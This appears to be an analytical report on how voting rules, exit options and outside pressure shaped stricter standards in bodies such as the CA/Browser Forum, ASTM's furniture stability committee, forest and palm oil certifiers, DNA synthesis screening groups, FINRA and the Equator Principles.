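Public ballot records can show which stricter proposals failed and which members voted against them, information that outsiders usually lack. When the same members vote several times on the same numerical requirement, the record also shows roughly how strict a requirement each member will accept. The CA/Browser Forum, which writes rules for website certificates, publishes its members' votes by name. Outsiders know some of a furniture safety committee's votes because CPSC staff attend its meetings and publish notes.

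### Why a shorter certificate is stricter

When someone opens a website, the browser checks its certificate, a file in which an organisation called an issuer vouches that the site controls its domain name. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each have a root program, through which they decide which issuers their software trusts and on what conditions. In the Forum, issuers and browser makers write a common standard, the Baseline Requirements, which root programs use as a minimum. Issuers follow it because browsers may otherwise reject their certificates.

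The members have argued for years about how long a certificate may last. An issuer checks a site at one moment, and the facts can change afterwards. An owner who sells a domain, for example, may still hold a valid certificate and be able to impersonate the site. The issuer can revoke a certificate, but browsers cannot check revocations reliably across the Internet.

Long certificate lifetimes also prolong the effects of mistakes. In 2019 an issuer could reuse a check for up to 825 days and then issue a certificate for another 825, so a faulty check could affect websites for four and a half years. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) proposed to halve that time. Much of the burden of shorter lifetimes falls on website owners, who have to replace their certificates more often and have no vote in the Forum.

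To pass, a ballot needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and more than half of the browser makers' votes, not counting abstentions. Either group can therefore block a ballot that the other supports.

| Ballot | Vote ended | Proposed maximum lifetime | Issuers: yes, no, abstain | Browser makers: yes, no, abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | February 2017 | 398 days, down from 39 months | 1, 24, 3 | 2, 2, 1 | Failed |
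| 193 | March 2017 | 825 days, down from 39 months | 24, 0, 3 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
| SC22 | September 2019 | 398 days, down from 825 | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 | Failed |
| SC-081v3 | April 2025 | 47 days by March 2029, down from 398 | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 | Passed |

### Two failed ballots and a compromise

Google proposed the 398-day limit in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017). Let's Encrypt was the only issuer to vote in favour. Among the browser makers, Google and Mozilla voted in favour, Microsoft and the Chinese company Qihoo 360 voted against, and Apple abstained.

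Three weeks later the members approved a limit of 825 days, about 27 months, in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017). Entrust Datacard, an issuer that had voted against 398 days, proposed it. Of the 24 issuers that rejected 398 days, 18 voted for 825, so if they voted sincerely, the shortest limit each would have accepted at the time was somewhere between the two. Mozilla abstained. Markham explained in *Voting has started on Ballot 193* (2017) that Mozilla did not want to oppose an improvement, but that members had not settled whether 825 days was the final limit or a step towards a shorter one.

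Google tried again in 2019. This time every browser maker that voted was in favour, but only 35 per cent of the issuers were. (The results page also states that the ballot met the two-thirds requirement for issuers, which is evidently a mistake, since it lists 11 yes votes and 20 no votes and declares that the ballot failed.)

In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) gave Entrust Datacard's reasons for voting no. He objected that the ballot addressed hypothetical problems and lacked a comprehensive security analysis. He also cited a survey by DigiCert, another issuer, in which 81 per cent of the customers who responded opposed the change and 70 per cent used no automation to replace certificates. The survey is good evidence that the change would be inconvenient for website owners, but nobody surveyed the websites' visitors, who are also at risk.

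The two-thirds threshold did not decide either failed ballot. In 2019 the proposal would also have lost under a simple majority of issuers, and it would have lost 18 to 20 if all members had voted as one group. The issuers could block it because they voted separately and most of them opposed it. The Forum's experience is therefore good evidence that a group with its own veto can hold back everyone else, but poor evidence that a few laggards can do the same to a willing majority.

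### Apple acts alone

At a Forum meeting in Bratislava in February 2020, five months after the second ballot failed, Apple announced its own limit of 398 days for publicly trusted certificates issued from 1 September 2020. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava* (2020), Apple's representative said the company felt the need to protect its users and would enforce the change through its root program. Google's representative supported the initiative, while Microsoft's promised an update later.

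The penalty was harsher than some issuers realised. Dean Coclin of DigiCert had assumed that Apple's devices would only reject a longer certificate. After other members corrected him, he reported in *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F* (Coclin, 2020) that Apple would also treat it as a policy violation and might stop trusting the issuer. An issuer that Apple no longer trusts can hardly sell certificates to any public website, whereas a rejected certificate inconveniences one customer.

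Apple could end the deadlock because a website usually shows the same certificate to all its visitors, and few sites are willing to turn away everyone with an iPhone. Issuers could still sell 825-day certificates under the Forum's rules, but almost nobody would want one. Apple therefore did not need a critical mass of orders, as a large buyer does when suppliers can survive on sales to other customers. Leaving the Forum would not have helped an issuer either, because it would still have needed Apple to trust its certificates.

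A browser maker acting alone in this way can make the limit stricter but not looser. If Apple had accepted ten-year certificates while Google refused them, websites would have had to follow Google. The strictest major browser sets the limit for everyone, even if that limit is a bad one. Website operators, not Apple, have to make the extra replacements, and those who do it by hand are more likely to miss one and have their site go offline.

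The issuers had reason to expect something like this. During discussion of the 2017 ballot, one participant warned that if the Forum could not agree, browsers would impose the change through their own programs. In *CFCA votes “NO” on Ballot 185*, Zhang (2017) objected on behalf of a Chinese issuer that root programs usually added to the common standard rather than discarding it.

Some issuers may have doubted the threat, and others may have preferred to let a browser maker take the blame. GlobalSign, which voted no in both 2017 and 2019, told its customers in *Apple Unilaterally Mandates One-Year SSL Certificate Validity Limit* that issuers had voted the limit down before Apple announced it. Such an issuer keeps its customers' goodwill and loses little by voting no.

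In July 2020 the CA/Browser Forum's members voted to add requirements from the browser makers' own programs to the common standard. *Ballot SC031* (2020) passed with 15 issuers in favour, four against and one abstaining. Seven of the 15 had voted against the 398-day limit ten months earlier. According to the proposal, an issuer that wants every browser to trust it must already meet the strictest combination of their policies. But the ballot covered many requirements, so issuers that voted for it did not necessarily support shorter certificate lifetimes.

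### From 398 days to 47

By 2025 Apple was making the proposals inside the Forum. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum certificate lifetime in steps from 398 days to 47, and cuts how long issuers may reuse a domain check from 398 days to ten. Voting ran from 4 to 11 April, and nobody voted no. Among the issuers that had opposed the 2019 ballot, six voted yes, including GlobalSign and GoDaddy, and three abstained.

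According to *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*, a page by the issuer SSL.com, since 11 March 2026 the company has issued certificates that last 198 days. The maximum lifetime falls to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029.

Nobody voted against the ballot, but some issuers may not have wanted a 47-day limit. After 2020, issuers had good reason to think that Apple might impose a shorter limit anyway, perhaps with less notice. Supporting the ballot at least gave them a four-year timetable. In *Shorter certificates are coming*, Helme regrets that the dates slipped between the first and third versions, which suggests that the browser makers made concessions on timing. But automation may also have made frequent replacement easier by then, and the vote counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

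### Chests of drawers and the 60-pound test

ASTM International, an American standards organisation, first adopted its stability standard for chests of drawers and similar furniture, F2057, in 2000. The test simulates a child climbing the unit by placing a weight on an open drawer, and the unit must not tip over. In 2018 the weight was 50 pounds (23 kg), and the standard covered only units more than 30 inches (76 cm) high.

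Under ASTM's regulations, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes in the subcommittee and then 90 per cent in the main committee, not counting abstentions. A member who votes no must give written reasons, which the subcommittee must consider. It may change the draft, persuade the member to withdraw the vote, or declare the objection "not persuasive", which also takes a two-thirds vote.

Notes by CPSC (2020) describe a proposal on how to apply the test weight that drew one negative vote, over the position of the weight. A subcommittee motion to declare the objection non-persuasive failed, so the proposal went back to a task group for new wording and another ballot. Two negative votes on a different proposal required only editorial changes. Under these rules, a lone objector can force a discussion but needs the support of more than a third of those voting to stop the draft.

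On 4 May 2018, members voted on a motion from the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports to raise the disputed test weight to 60 pounds (27 kg). Parents of two children killed by falling dressers spoke at the meeting. CPSC's *ASTM F15.42 (Furniture Safety) Subcommittee Meeting* (2018) records that the motion failed, with nine votes in favour, 20 against and eight abstentions. Members postponed a second motion, to remove the 30-inch height limit.

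Fifty pounds is heavier than about 95 per cent of five-year-olds, and 60 pounds is heavier than about 95 per cent of six-year-olds. The American Home Furnishings Alliance (AHFA), a trade association that voted against the change, argued that it would prevent few deaths. Furniture World's *AHFA Opposes Changes to Stability Standard Proposed by Consumer Reports* (2018) reports AHFA's figures, in which 153 of the 159 children under six who died in such accidents between 2000 and 2016 were younger than five, and five of the other six deaths also involved a falling television.

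Opponents also said there was no clear evidence that 50 pounds was too little. None of the furniture in accidents with a known manufacturer had met the 2014 version of the standard. But investigators knew the manufacturer in only 6 per cent of the fatal accidents in the data, so this was weak evidence that the standard worked. The children's ages do not establish whether 50 pounds was enough either, because a dresser that can hold 60 pounds also gives a lighter child a larger margin of safety, for example on a thick carpet.

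Consumer Reports answered that a stricter standard was feasible, because 16 of the 30 units it tested had passed with 60 pounds. AHFA replied that products from 11 or 12 companies could not represent an industry with hundreds of manufacturers. This could be true, but AHFA would likely also say it if some of the other manufacturers' products would fail the stricter test.

As in the Forum's failed ballots, the proposal lacked even a simple majority, so ASTM's high thresholds did not decide the result. If the motion had passed, the change would have gone to a formal ballot of the whole consumer products committee, including members who had not attended the meeting. CPSC's notes give only the totals, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 20 no votes came from manufacturers.

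The height limit was easier to change. Furniture World's *Changes Proposed for Furniture Stability Standard in 2019* reports that the subcommittee agreed in principle in November to include lower units. The original limit excluded nightstands, which were then small and often had only one drawer, but manufacturers had since begun making larger ones.

### How the law changed the fallback

CPSC began work on a mandatory rule in November 2017, six months before the subcommittee rejected the 60-pound test. But the threat was distant, because the agency first had to find the voluntary standard inadequate or unlikely to be widely followed, hear objections, and compare costs with benefits. The commissioners voted three to one for a rule in October 2022. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2022) set an effective date of 24 May 2023.

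Congress then gave the industry another way to avoid a rule written by CPSC. The STURDY Act, signed in December 2022, called for tests that simulate children weighing up to 60 pounds. It allowed CPSC either to write a new rule or to adopt a voluntary standard that met the Act's requirements. ASTM had published a new version, F2057-23, by early February 2023.

This version includes the weight that the subcommittee had rejected in 2018. In one test that Woodworking Network describes, the unit has to support 60 pounds for 30 seconds without tipping over, with all its drawers open and a block under its back to imitate carpet. The commissioners voted three to one on 19 April to adopt this version, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023), and the agency's own rule never took effect.

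The ASTM standard is now compulsory for units made after 1 September 2023. It covers units at least 27 inches (69 cm) high, as the agency's rule would have. But CPSC's *Clothing Storage Units* also lists a minimum of 3.2 cubic feet of enclosed storage for the standard, whereas the agency's rule would have applied above 1.3 cubic feet. The switch may therefore have left some small units outside the law.

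The industry also expected the ASTM tests to be cheaper to meet. Home News Now's *Stakeholders applaud CPSC vote to accept ASTM F2057-23* reports that companies thought they would need to add roughly half as much weight as under the agency's rule. They also complained that the agency's more complicated test gave inconsistent results. Consumer Reports welcomed the ASTM standard too, so its adoption was not a win for manufacturers alone.

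A change in the fallback explains much of this. In 2018, members who voted no could keep the 50-pound test. By early 2023, they faced an agency rule with a fixed date and an Act that required 60 pounds. AHFA, which had voted against 60 pounds, joined parents and consumer groups in supporting both the Act and the new standard. Its change of position makes sense if companies mind a costly requirement less when it also binds their competitors. In 2018, eight of the 13 manufacturers that answered Consumer Reports said they would support a mandatory rule.

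### One powerful member or a new law

Apple put its limit into effect a year after the failed ballot of 2019. The 60-pound test for furniture became compulsory more than five years after the failed motion. But CPSC had to publish its evidence, answer comments and hold a public hearing, while Apple could decide by itself. Website owners who disliked the 398-day limit had no comparable way to challenge it.

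Apple can impose a stricter rule alone because its users cannot easily switch to another company's list of trusted certificate issuers. Few industries have a member with that power. A furniture shop that insisted on a 60-pound test would probably have lost sales to shops that did not, because a family can buy a cheaper dresser elsewhere. In most industries, then, members who want a stricter standard but lose the vote have to persuade large buyers, insurers or the government to act.

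Neither dispute shows how often deadlocks end with a stricter standard. Both attracted attention partly because someone outside the ordinary voting procedure eventually broke the deadlock. Where nobody has that power, members may give up after one failed ballot or never hold a vote.

Even complete ballot records omit proposals that members never put to a vote because they expected to lose. Members may also withdraw a draft that has majority support but would fall just short of two-thirds. A supermajority rule matters most in these cases, so counting failed ballots can easily understate its effect.

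Some of the bargaining also takes place in private. Coclin's message about Apple's penalties followed a discussion on the Forum's private mailing list, and the bylaws discourage members from reposting its messages. ASTM discloses even less. Its public page for a proposed standard on recliners shows that negative votes need resolution, but not who cast them or what changes those voters want (ASTM, 2023).

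## Rival standards in one industry: timber, palm oil and synthetic DNA

When two bodies write standards for the same product, the buyers and the legal minimum are largely the same for both. If producers' vetoes weaken standards, the body that gives producers more say should have the weaker standard.

But comparing rival bodies does not hold constant who founded or joined each one. Suppose three heater companies with cheap designs leave the industry's standards body, set up their own and adopt a limit of 120 °C, while the old body keeps a limit of 90 °C. If the new body requires unanimity and the old one requires two-thirds, unanimity will appear to have weakened the limit by 30 degrees, but the three founders wanted 120 °C and would have chosen it under any rule. The two bodies also watch each other, so neither standard shows what that body would have adopted without a rival.

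### Two labels for American timber

Environmental groups and their allies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a treaty to protect forests. Each member belongs to an economic, social or environmental chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, and a measure needs the support of all three. The economic chamber can therefore block a measure, but a single timber company cannot. Timber companies share that chamber with retailers and other businesses.

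The American Forest & Paper Association, the producers' trade group, founded the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as a more lenient alternative. Together, the two programmes cover about a third of the commercially harvested timberland in the United States, including most of the corporate-owned land.

The two forest certification programs now make decisions in more similar ways than their origins suggest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs*, both negotiate their standards among environmental, social and economic interests. Comparing them is therefore a poor way to test the effect of voting rules, but a better way to test whether a body's founders still influence its standard decades later.

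The FSC also has rules at two levels. National bodies write the detailed requirements but cannot revise the international principles and criteria above them (FSC, 2026). American producers therefore cannot remove a criterion they dislike by winning a vote at home.

The current American standards differ most where the FSC sets a number or gives somebody outside the company a say:

| Subject | SFI, 2022 standard | FSC, 2026 standard |
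|---|---|---|
| Clear-cuts | Average of no more than 120 acres (about 50 hectares) | Maximum opening sizes in three regions |
| Stream buffers | Protection programmes and official best practices, no set width | Minimum widths in most regions |
| Conservation areas | No fixed share of the land | At least 10% of the land |
| Indigenous peoples' rights | Written policy, with a duty to confer on public land | Consent needed for work that may affect their rights |

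The clear-cut limit in SFI (2022) applies to an average, so a company can make one clear-cut of 300 acres if it also makes one of 20 acres and one of 40. The company may exceed even the average for ecological reasons or after a natural disaster. US federal rules for national forests (eCFR) generally cap a single opening at 60 acres in the Douglas-fir forests of the Pacific states, but they do not apply to private land.

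An undated BuildingGreen opinion article critical of the SFI puts the average allowable clear-cut under the FSC at about 40 acres. But the FSC's limits vary by region, and most regions have no maximum. Where a maximum exists, a company can raise it by 20 per cent by letting trees grow until their average yearly growth peaks, and by another 20 per cent for every ten years it waits after that. A 40-acre limit would rise to 48 acres, then to 56 after the first ten years of waiting.

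The difference between the stream rules also varies by region. On the Pacific coast, the FSC requires a buffer of at least 150 feet (46 metres) on each side of any stream that supports native fish or supplies drinking water. Companies may take single trees or small groups from the outer part but may not clear-cut it. Along one mile of stream, the two buffers cover about 36 acres. In the Southeast, the FSC sets no width and refers companies to their state's best practices, much as the SFI does everywhere. A producer there gives up much less by choosing the stricter label.

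### How the two timber standards changed

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether competition between the programmes was raising standards, lowering them or making them more alike. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, found that much of this disagreement arose because researchers defined stringency differently. They distinguished how many issues a standard covers, how far its requirements are mandatory and specific, and the level it sets. They then compared both American standards on 48 social and environmental issues between 2008 and 2016.

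The number of issues each programme covered hardly changed. Both added mandatory requirements, but the FSC added more, so the gap between them widened, a pattern Judge-Lord and colleagues call upward divergence. The FSC's additions were more likely to cost companies money, while many of the SFI's may have benefited them. Companies can gain, for example, when a programme requires all its members to contribute to something that improves the industry's reputation.

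By contrast, Stephen Maurer, who helped develop the critical-mass model, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* that competition for supporters has steadily narrowed the differences between timber standards backed by activists and those backed by industry. Both claims could be true, because two standards can cover the same issues and still have very different requirements. The evidence from the 48 issues is stronger on mandatory requirements, because Maurer's essay gives no measurements.

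It is less clear that competition caused the increase. Both programmes began to address carbon emissions in 2010, for example, but Judge-Lord and colleagues could not tell whether one was reacting to the other or both to something else. The study also covers only written requirements, not how strictly auditors apply them.

The FSC has since both tightened and loosened its American standard. According to FSC US (2025), the organisation's American branch, the previous version had no general minimum for conservation areas, so the 10 per cent rule is new. But the new version also makes exceptions to the regional limits on openings and stream buffers somewhat easier to get. Under the old version, a company had to show, after extensive work with experts, that its alternative was at least as good as the regional rule. Now it can use less rigorous evidence and has to meet only the more general requirement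 behind that rule. For a stream on the Pacific coast, it would have to show that its alternative protects the water, even if a 150-foot buffer would protect it better.

The SFI, the industry's programme, was the first of the two to require planning for climate change. Under its 2022 standard, companies had to identify climate risks to their forests, write an adaptation plan and report on it every year, while the FSC's American standard barely mentioned the subject. The FSC's new version requires similar planning. The FSC's old and new versions are both valid until 30 September 2027, according to FSC US (2026), and companies have longer to meet the climate requirements.

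Adaptation planning fits the pattern that Judge-Lord and colleagues found, because it can protect a company's own timber. The rules that only the FSC has, such as the 10 per cent minimum, take land out of ordinary production. Producers could avoid those costs by using the other label, so they did not need a veto inside the FSC.

Whether timber suppliers adopt the stricter standard depends on their customers. Activists campaigned against large retailers, and in 1999 Home Depot announced that it intended to switch to suppliers that met rules only the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) had at the time. Other home improvement chains followed. But many builders kept buying the cheapest lumber from small landowners, who had little reason to seek the FSC label or its rival. The FSC's stricter rules therefore reached mainly the large suppliers that depended on those chains.

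### Palm oil: a stricter group inside the same body

Companies and environmental groups founded the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil in 2004 to reduce the damage that plantations do to tropical forests. It has seven groups of members: growers, processors and traders, manufacturers, retailers, banks and investors, environmental organisations, and social organisations. A task force drawn from these groups drafts the standard by consensus, and a general assembly of the members then votes on it by simple majority. A grower that objects to a requirement has most influence during drafting, because the assembly usually votes on the finished text.

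The Roundtable revised its criteria in 2013. It already prohibited growers from replacing primary forest or areas of high conservation value, but gave less protection to other forests that store large amounts of carbon. In the new criteria, it told growers to avoid extensive planting on peat, which releases carbon when drained, but did not prohibit all new planting there.

Several members considered this too weak. In the same year, growers including Agropalma and Daabon formed the Palm Oil Innovation Group with environmental organisations including Greenpeace and WWF. Its charter added stricter rules on forests, peat, pesticides and workers' rights to the Roundtable's standard. The growers kept their Roundtable certification, so they could follow stricter rules without losing their votes in the larger body. If they had resigned, as firms in the membership models do after losing a vote, they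 would have left the Roundtable to its more reluctant members.

In November 2018 the Roundtable adopted criteria that included much of what the group wanted on forests and peat. The criteria prohibited new planting on peat of any depth and required growers to identify and protect forests with high carbon stocks before clearing land. But they allowed for different procedures in countries that still have extensive forests.

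Large buyers are at least as likely as the breakaway group to have caused the change, although the order of events suggests that the group did. Wilmar, the largest palm oil trader, announced in December 2013 that it would stop buying from suppliers that cleared forests or planted on peat, and other traders adopted similar policies. By 2018, many growers had to meet such rules to keep their customers, whatever the Roundtable decided, so they gave up less by agreeing to the stricter criteria than they would have in 2013. The Roundtable also had to review its standard every five years, so some revision was due in any case.

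These explanations are hard to separate because the same environmental organisations were often behind both. Greenpeace helped to found the group while also campaigning against traders and the brands they supplied. The group itself may have contributed by showing that a working plantation could follow the rules, which made it harder for other growers to call them impossible. A better test would look at the demands that were in the group's charter but not in the traders' policies, and count how many the Roundtable adopted. If it adopted only what the traders already required, the breakaway group probably had little influence.

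Growers also had easier options. Indonesia and Malaysia have national palm oil standards, and the Roundtable certifies only about a fifth of the world's palm oil. A grower whose customers do not ask for that certificate can ignore the 2018 criteria.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some companies make DNA to order for researchers. After scientists had used synthetic DNA to rebuild the polio and 1918 influenza viruses, the industry began to worry that a terrorist might order parts of a dangerous virus. A supplier can check an order by comparing its sequence with those of known pathogens, but a person or a program then has to interpret the matches. Many are harmless, because dangerous microbes share genes with harmless relatives.

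In 2007 a small German trade association began to write a standard for screening synthetic DNA orders. After long negotiations, its members agreed that biologists with doctorates would examine some orders. Each examination could take up to two hours. In 2009 several larger suppliers, most of them American, proposed a cheaper system that relied on software. The journal *Nature* reported that a "standards war" had broken out.

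The rivalry ended within months. The German association finalised its standard that autumn, and two large Chinese suppliers announced that they would follow it. In November the larger suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol also required an expert to review orders that the software had flagged. The two standards were nearly the same in substance.

The theory of critical mass only partly explains this. The Chinese suppliers probably wanted to keep Western customers, particularly large drug companies. But AstraZeneca, a major customer that sent an observer to the German association's meeting in October, avoided endorsing any particular level of screening. No group of buyers had announced that it would refuse DNA screened by software alone.

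The suppliers' fear for their reputations is a more likely reason. Once the dispute was public, a company that chose the cheaper standard would have looked careless about biological weapons. Its rivals had also weakened the argument that expert review was too expensive. Maurer notes in The Regulatory Review that a claim that a standard is unaffordable is hard to settle by debate, but becomes much less convincing once some companies already follow it. The extra cost was also limited, because experts had to examine only some orders.

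In late November 2009, the American government published draft guidance that was not binding and relied on software to identify dangerous sequences. Many executives argued that they were already doing more than the government wanted, and the industry largely stopped working on stricter standards. Suppliers no longer expected a demanding law, so they gained little by improving their own rules.

The government's final guidance, issued in October 2010, makes the contrast less sharp. It advised suppliers to have staff who could interpret screening results, and to investigate the customer when an order raised concerns. The government therefore also came to expect human judgement, though it left suppliers more freedom in how to use it.

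The third version of the consortium's protocol, from 2024, still combines automated screening with expert review and requires members to check who their customers are. But membership is voluntary, so a customer that a member turns away can try a supplier outside the consortium. A 2024 US framework would have closed part of this gap by requiring researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025, a presidential order called for officials to revise or replace it.

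### When competition raises the standard

Competition between standards is most likely to raise them when buyers can tell the labels apart and insist on the stricter one. Suppose a company sells a million heaters a year and makes $10 on each under a lax label. A strict label would cost it an extra $1.50 per heater, or $1.5 million a year. If a chain that buys 30 per cent of the heaters insists on the strict label, the company switches, because refusing would lose it $3 million in profit. If the chain accepts either label, the company keeps the lax one. The company would also switch for a chain that buys any share above 15 per cent, unless it can cheaply run a separate production line for that chain's orders.

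This is roughly what happened when Home Depot favoured the FSC and when the palm oil traders changed their buying policies, but not among the builders who bought uncertified lumber. Competition can even weaken the stricter standard, because the people who write it may soften it to stop members from moving to the other label. That would fit the success of comments calling for weaker rules in van der Ven's study, though nobody has shown that the FSC made exceptions easier for this reason.

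The gene synthesis suppliers raised their standard without an ultimatum from their customers, but their case was unusual because there were few large suppliers, the press was watching, and the stricter practice added little work to most orders. A timber company that would have to give up a tenth of its land under a strict standard has much more to gain from a lax label, and few furniture buyers will ask how wide a buffer the company left beside streams.

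Leaders who lose a vote can form a stricter group without the laggards' permission. But they do better to keep their seats in the larger body, as the palm oil growers did, so that they can still vote there if customers or the government later give the laggards a reason to follow.

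## Case histories from finance: brokers, project lenders and climate pledges by banks

Federal law requires almost every American firm that trades securities for the public to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so a broker that dislikes FINRA's rules generally cannot resign and stay in business, whereas a palm oil grower can leave its certification body and go on selling palm oil. Other financial bodies let members leave by sending a letter. They include the Equator Principles, a standard for banks that lend to large construction projects, and, until 2025, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which set climate requirements for banks. In all three cases, whether members could leave mattered more than the voting rule, though the three regulate such different things that comparing them is a rough test at best.

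### Who decides at FINRA

FINRA is a private self-regulatory body funded by its member firms. It was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), founded in 1939, merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. According to the Cato Institute (2026), taking part is "practically indispensable" for most brokers, and FINRA can investigate firms, fine them and exclude them from the market. A dissatisfied firm's main way out is to become an investment adviser, which answers directly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or to a state, but the firm must then give up the commissions it earns as a broker.

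Public governors must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which discusses plans to copy FINRA for AI. It also reports a worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors develop their own conflicts of interest. The chair can still come from the industry. The current chair, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial (FINRA, 2026).

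FINRA describes its rulemaking process in ten steps. Anyone may suggest a rule, including a member firm, an investor or the SEC. FINRA's staff draft it, estimate its economic effects and consult committees, two of which represent small and large firms. The board then either publishes the draft for comment, usually for one to two months, or sends it straight to the SEC. The SEC then publishes it for comment, generally for 21 days, and may ask for changes. It has up to 240 days to approve or reject the rule, based on whether the rule is consistent with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

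| Decision | Who makes it | What member firms can do |
|---|---|---|
| Seven industry seats on the board | Member firms, in groups by size | Vote |
| Changes to the by-laws | Board, members and SEC | Vote |
| Rules of conduct | Board and SEC | Comment, and advise through committees |
| Appeals in disciplinary cases | A council with a non-industry majority | Vote on some of its industry seats |

Member firms therefore have no vote on the rules that govern how they treat customers. A laggard cannot block a stricter rule by refusing consent or escape it by resigning, though it can still try to persuade the staff and the board. In September 2025 the board approved a plan to drop the $25,000 minimum that frequent day traders must keep in their accounts and instead apply FINRA's ordinary borrowing limits to their trades during the day. FINRA (2025) said the proposal incorporated feedback from member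 firms, industry groups and investors. The new rule would give more freedom to a trader with $5,000 and to the firm that earns money from the trades.

### A duty that goes beyond the statute

FINRA's Rule 2010 requires firms to observe "high standards of commercial honor and just and equitable principles of trade". The Exchange Act requires bodies like FINRA to have rules that promote such principles, but the Act's main antifraud provision covers only deception, and usually only deliberate deception.

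Suppose a travelling client tells her broker to sign a form on her behalf. Nobody has deceived her and she loses nothing, so a fraud case would fail. FINRA still disciplines brokers for this under Rule 2010, because a firm's records are unreliable if its staff sign them in customers' names.

The rule is stricter than the statute because it is broader, but its vagueness gives enforcers wide discretion. They may charge one broker and not another for the same conduct. The NASD had the same rule, along with many more specific ones, and its record in the 1990s shows that a strict text can have little effect.

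### The NASD and the Nasdaq dealers

The NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. These dealers, called market makers, quote one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and they keep the difference. Nasdaq prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. The gap between the two prices therefore rarely fell below a quarter of a dollar. With a quarter-dollar gap, buying and selling 1,000 shares cost an investor $250, compared with $125 for a gap of one eighth. It seemed unlikely that dozens of competing dealers would all avoid the same prices without some understanding.

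The *Los Angeles Times* published its own investigation that October. The SEC then spent 19 months on the case, the newspaper reported in *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq*. In August 1996 the SEC announced that the NASD had failed to enforce its own rules and federal law (SEC 1996). The NASD accepted a formal censure without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC criticised the NASD for lax enforcement of its trade-reporting rules and of the rule that dealers must trade at the prices they quote. The NASD had focused its enforcement on traders who used its automatic system for small orders. Dealers disliked these traders because they quickly took advantage of prices that dealers had been slow to update. The SEC concluded that the dealers' "undue influence" was partly responsible for these failures.

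None of this required a vote against a stricter rule. The dealers needed the NASD and could not leave it, but they could influence whom it investigated, the part of stringency that is hardest for outsiders to observe. DeMarzo and colleagues' model of self-regulation predicts lax enforcement wherever members do not expect the government to intervene. The SEC had ample formal power to intervene. According to the Cato Institute, Congress widened that power in 1975 by making more of the self-regulators' rules and disciplinary decisions subject to federal approval or review and by letting the SEC alter their rules. But two professors and a newspaper, rather than the SEC, drew attention to the dealers' prices.

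As part of the settlement, the NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. It moved regulation into a separate subsidiary and gave people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its boards. Its staff, rather than committees of dealers, now decided whom to charge, and professional hearing officers ran the disciplinary panels. In the month of the settlement, the SEC also adopted rules requiring dealers to display customers' orders that offered a better price. Because control of enforcement changed and the legal minimum rose at about the same time, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the narrower price gaps that followed.

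### The Equator Principles: strict about procedure

Ten banks launched the Equator Principles in 2003, after environmental groups campaigned against them for financing dams, mines and pipelines. The standard draws on the rules of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to companies. It covers project finance, meaning loans repaid from a project's own income, for projects that cost at least $10 million, according to the Equator Principles Association's *The Equator Principles*. It also covers some related loans and advice.

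A borrower must assess the project's effects on people and the environment, consult affected communities, and give them a way to complain. The bank writes these duties into the loan contract. They can add a great deal to a borrower's obligations where national law requires little. In "designated countries", rich countries that the banks consider well governed, complying with national law is mostly enough.

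The Equator Principles Association's *Governance Rules* (2022) forbid member banks from financing a project whose owner will not or cannot comply. But they provide for removing a bank only if it fails to report or to pay its fee. Each bank checks its own compliance, and the association says it has no authority to respond to complaints about a particular project.

Members manage the Equator Principles by consensus "as far as is practically possible". When they vote on a material change, more than half of them must take part, and two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. Minor changes need only a simple majority, and an elected steering committee decides which changes are minor, which gives it some control over the threshold. Any five members can put forward a proposal. UK Export Finance counted 129 members besides itself in *UKEF's implementation of the Equator Principles* (2025).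 If all 130 voted yes or no, 44 could block a material change.

### The revision of 2019

The fourth and current version of the Equator Principles came out of a dispute about an American oil pipeline. In 2016 the Standing Rock Sioux and their supporters protested against the Dakota Access Pipeline, which several Equator banks had helped finance. The United States is a designated country under the principles, so the banks had relied largely on American law for the treatment of Indigenous peoples. In 2017 ten members called on the association to tighten the standard, and the association began a two-year review.

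The new version of the Equator Principles strengthened the standards for banks on climate risk and human rights, including for projects in designated countries. It did not give Indigenous communities a veto, and it kept the distinction between designated countries and the rest. Johan Frijns, director of the campaign group BankTrack, called the new version "hardly distinguishable from the 2013 version", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New set of Equator Principles fails to act on indigenous rights*.

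Members approved it almost unanimously. The Equator Principles Association's *Equator Principles Annual Meeting 2019* (2019) reports that 98.7 per cent of participants voted in favour, on a turnout of "approx. 85". It does not specify whether that means 85 banks or 85 per cent, but with 101 members the two are nearly the same. About one participating bank therefore did not vote in favour. If the two-thirds threshold of the 2022 rules already applied, the stricter standard would have passed even if 28 participating banks had not supported it.

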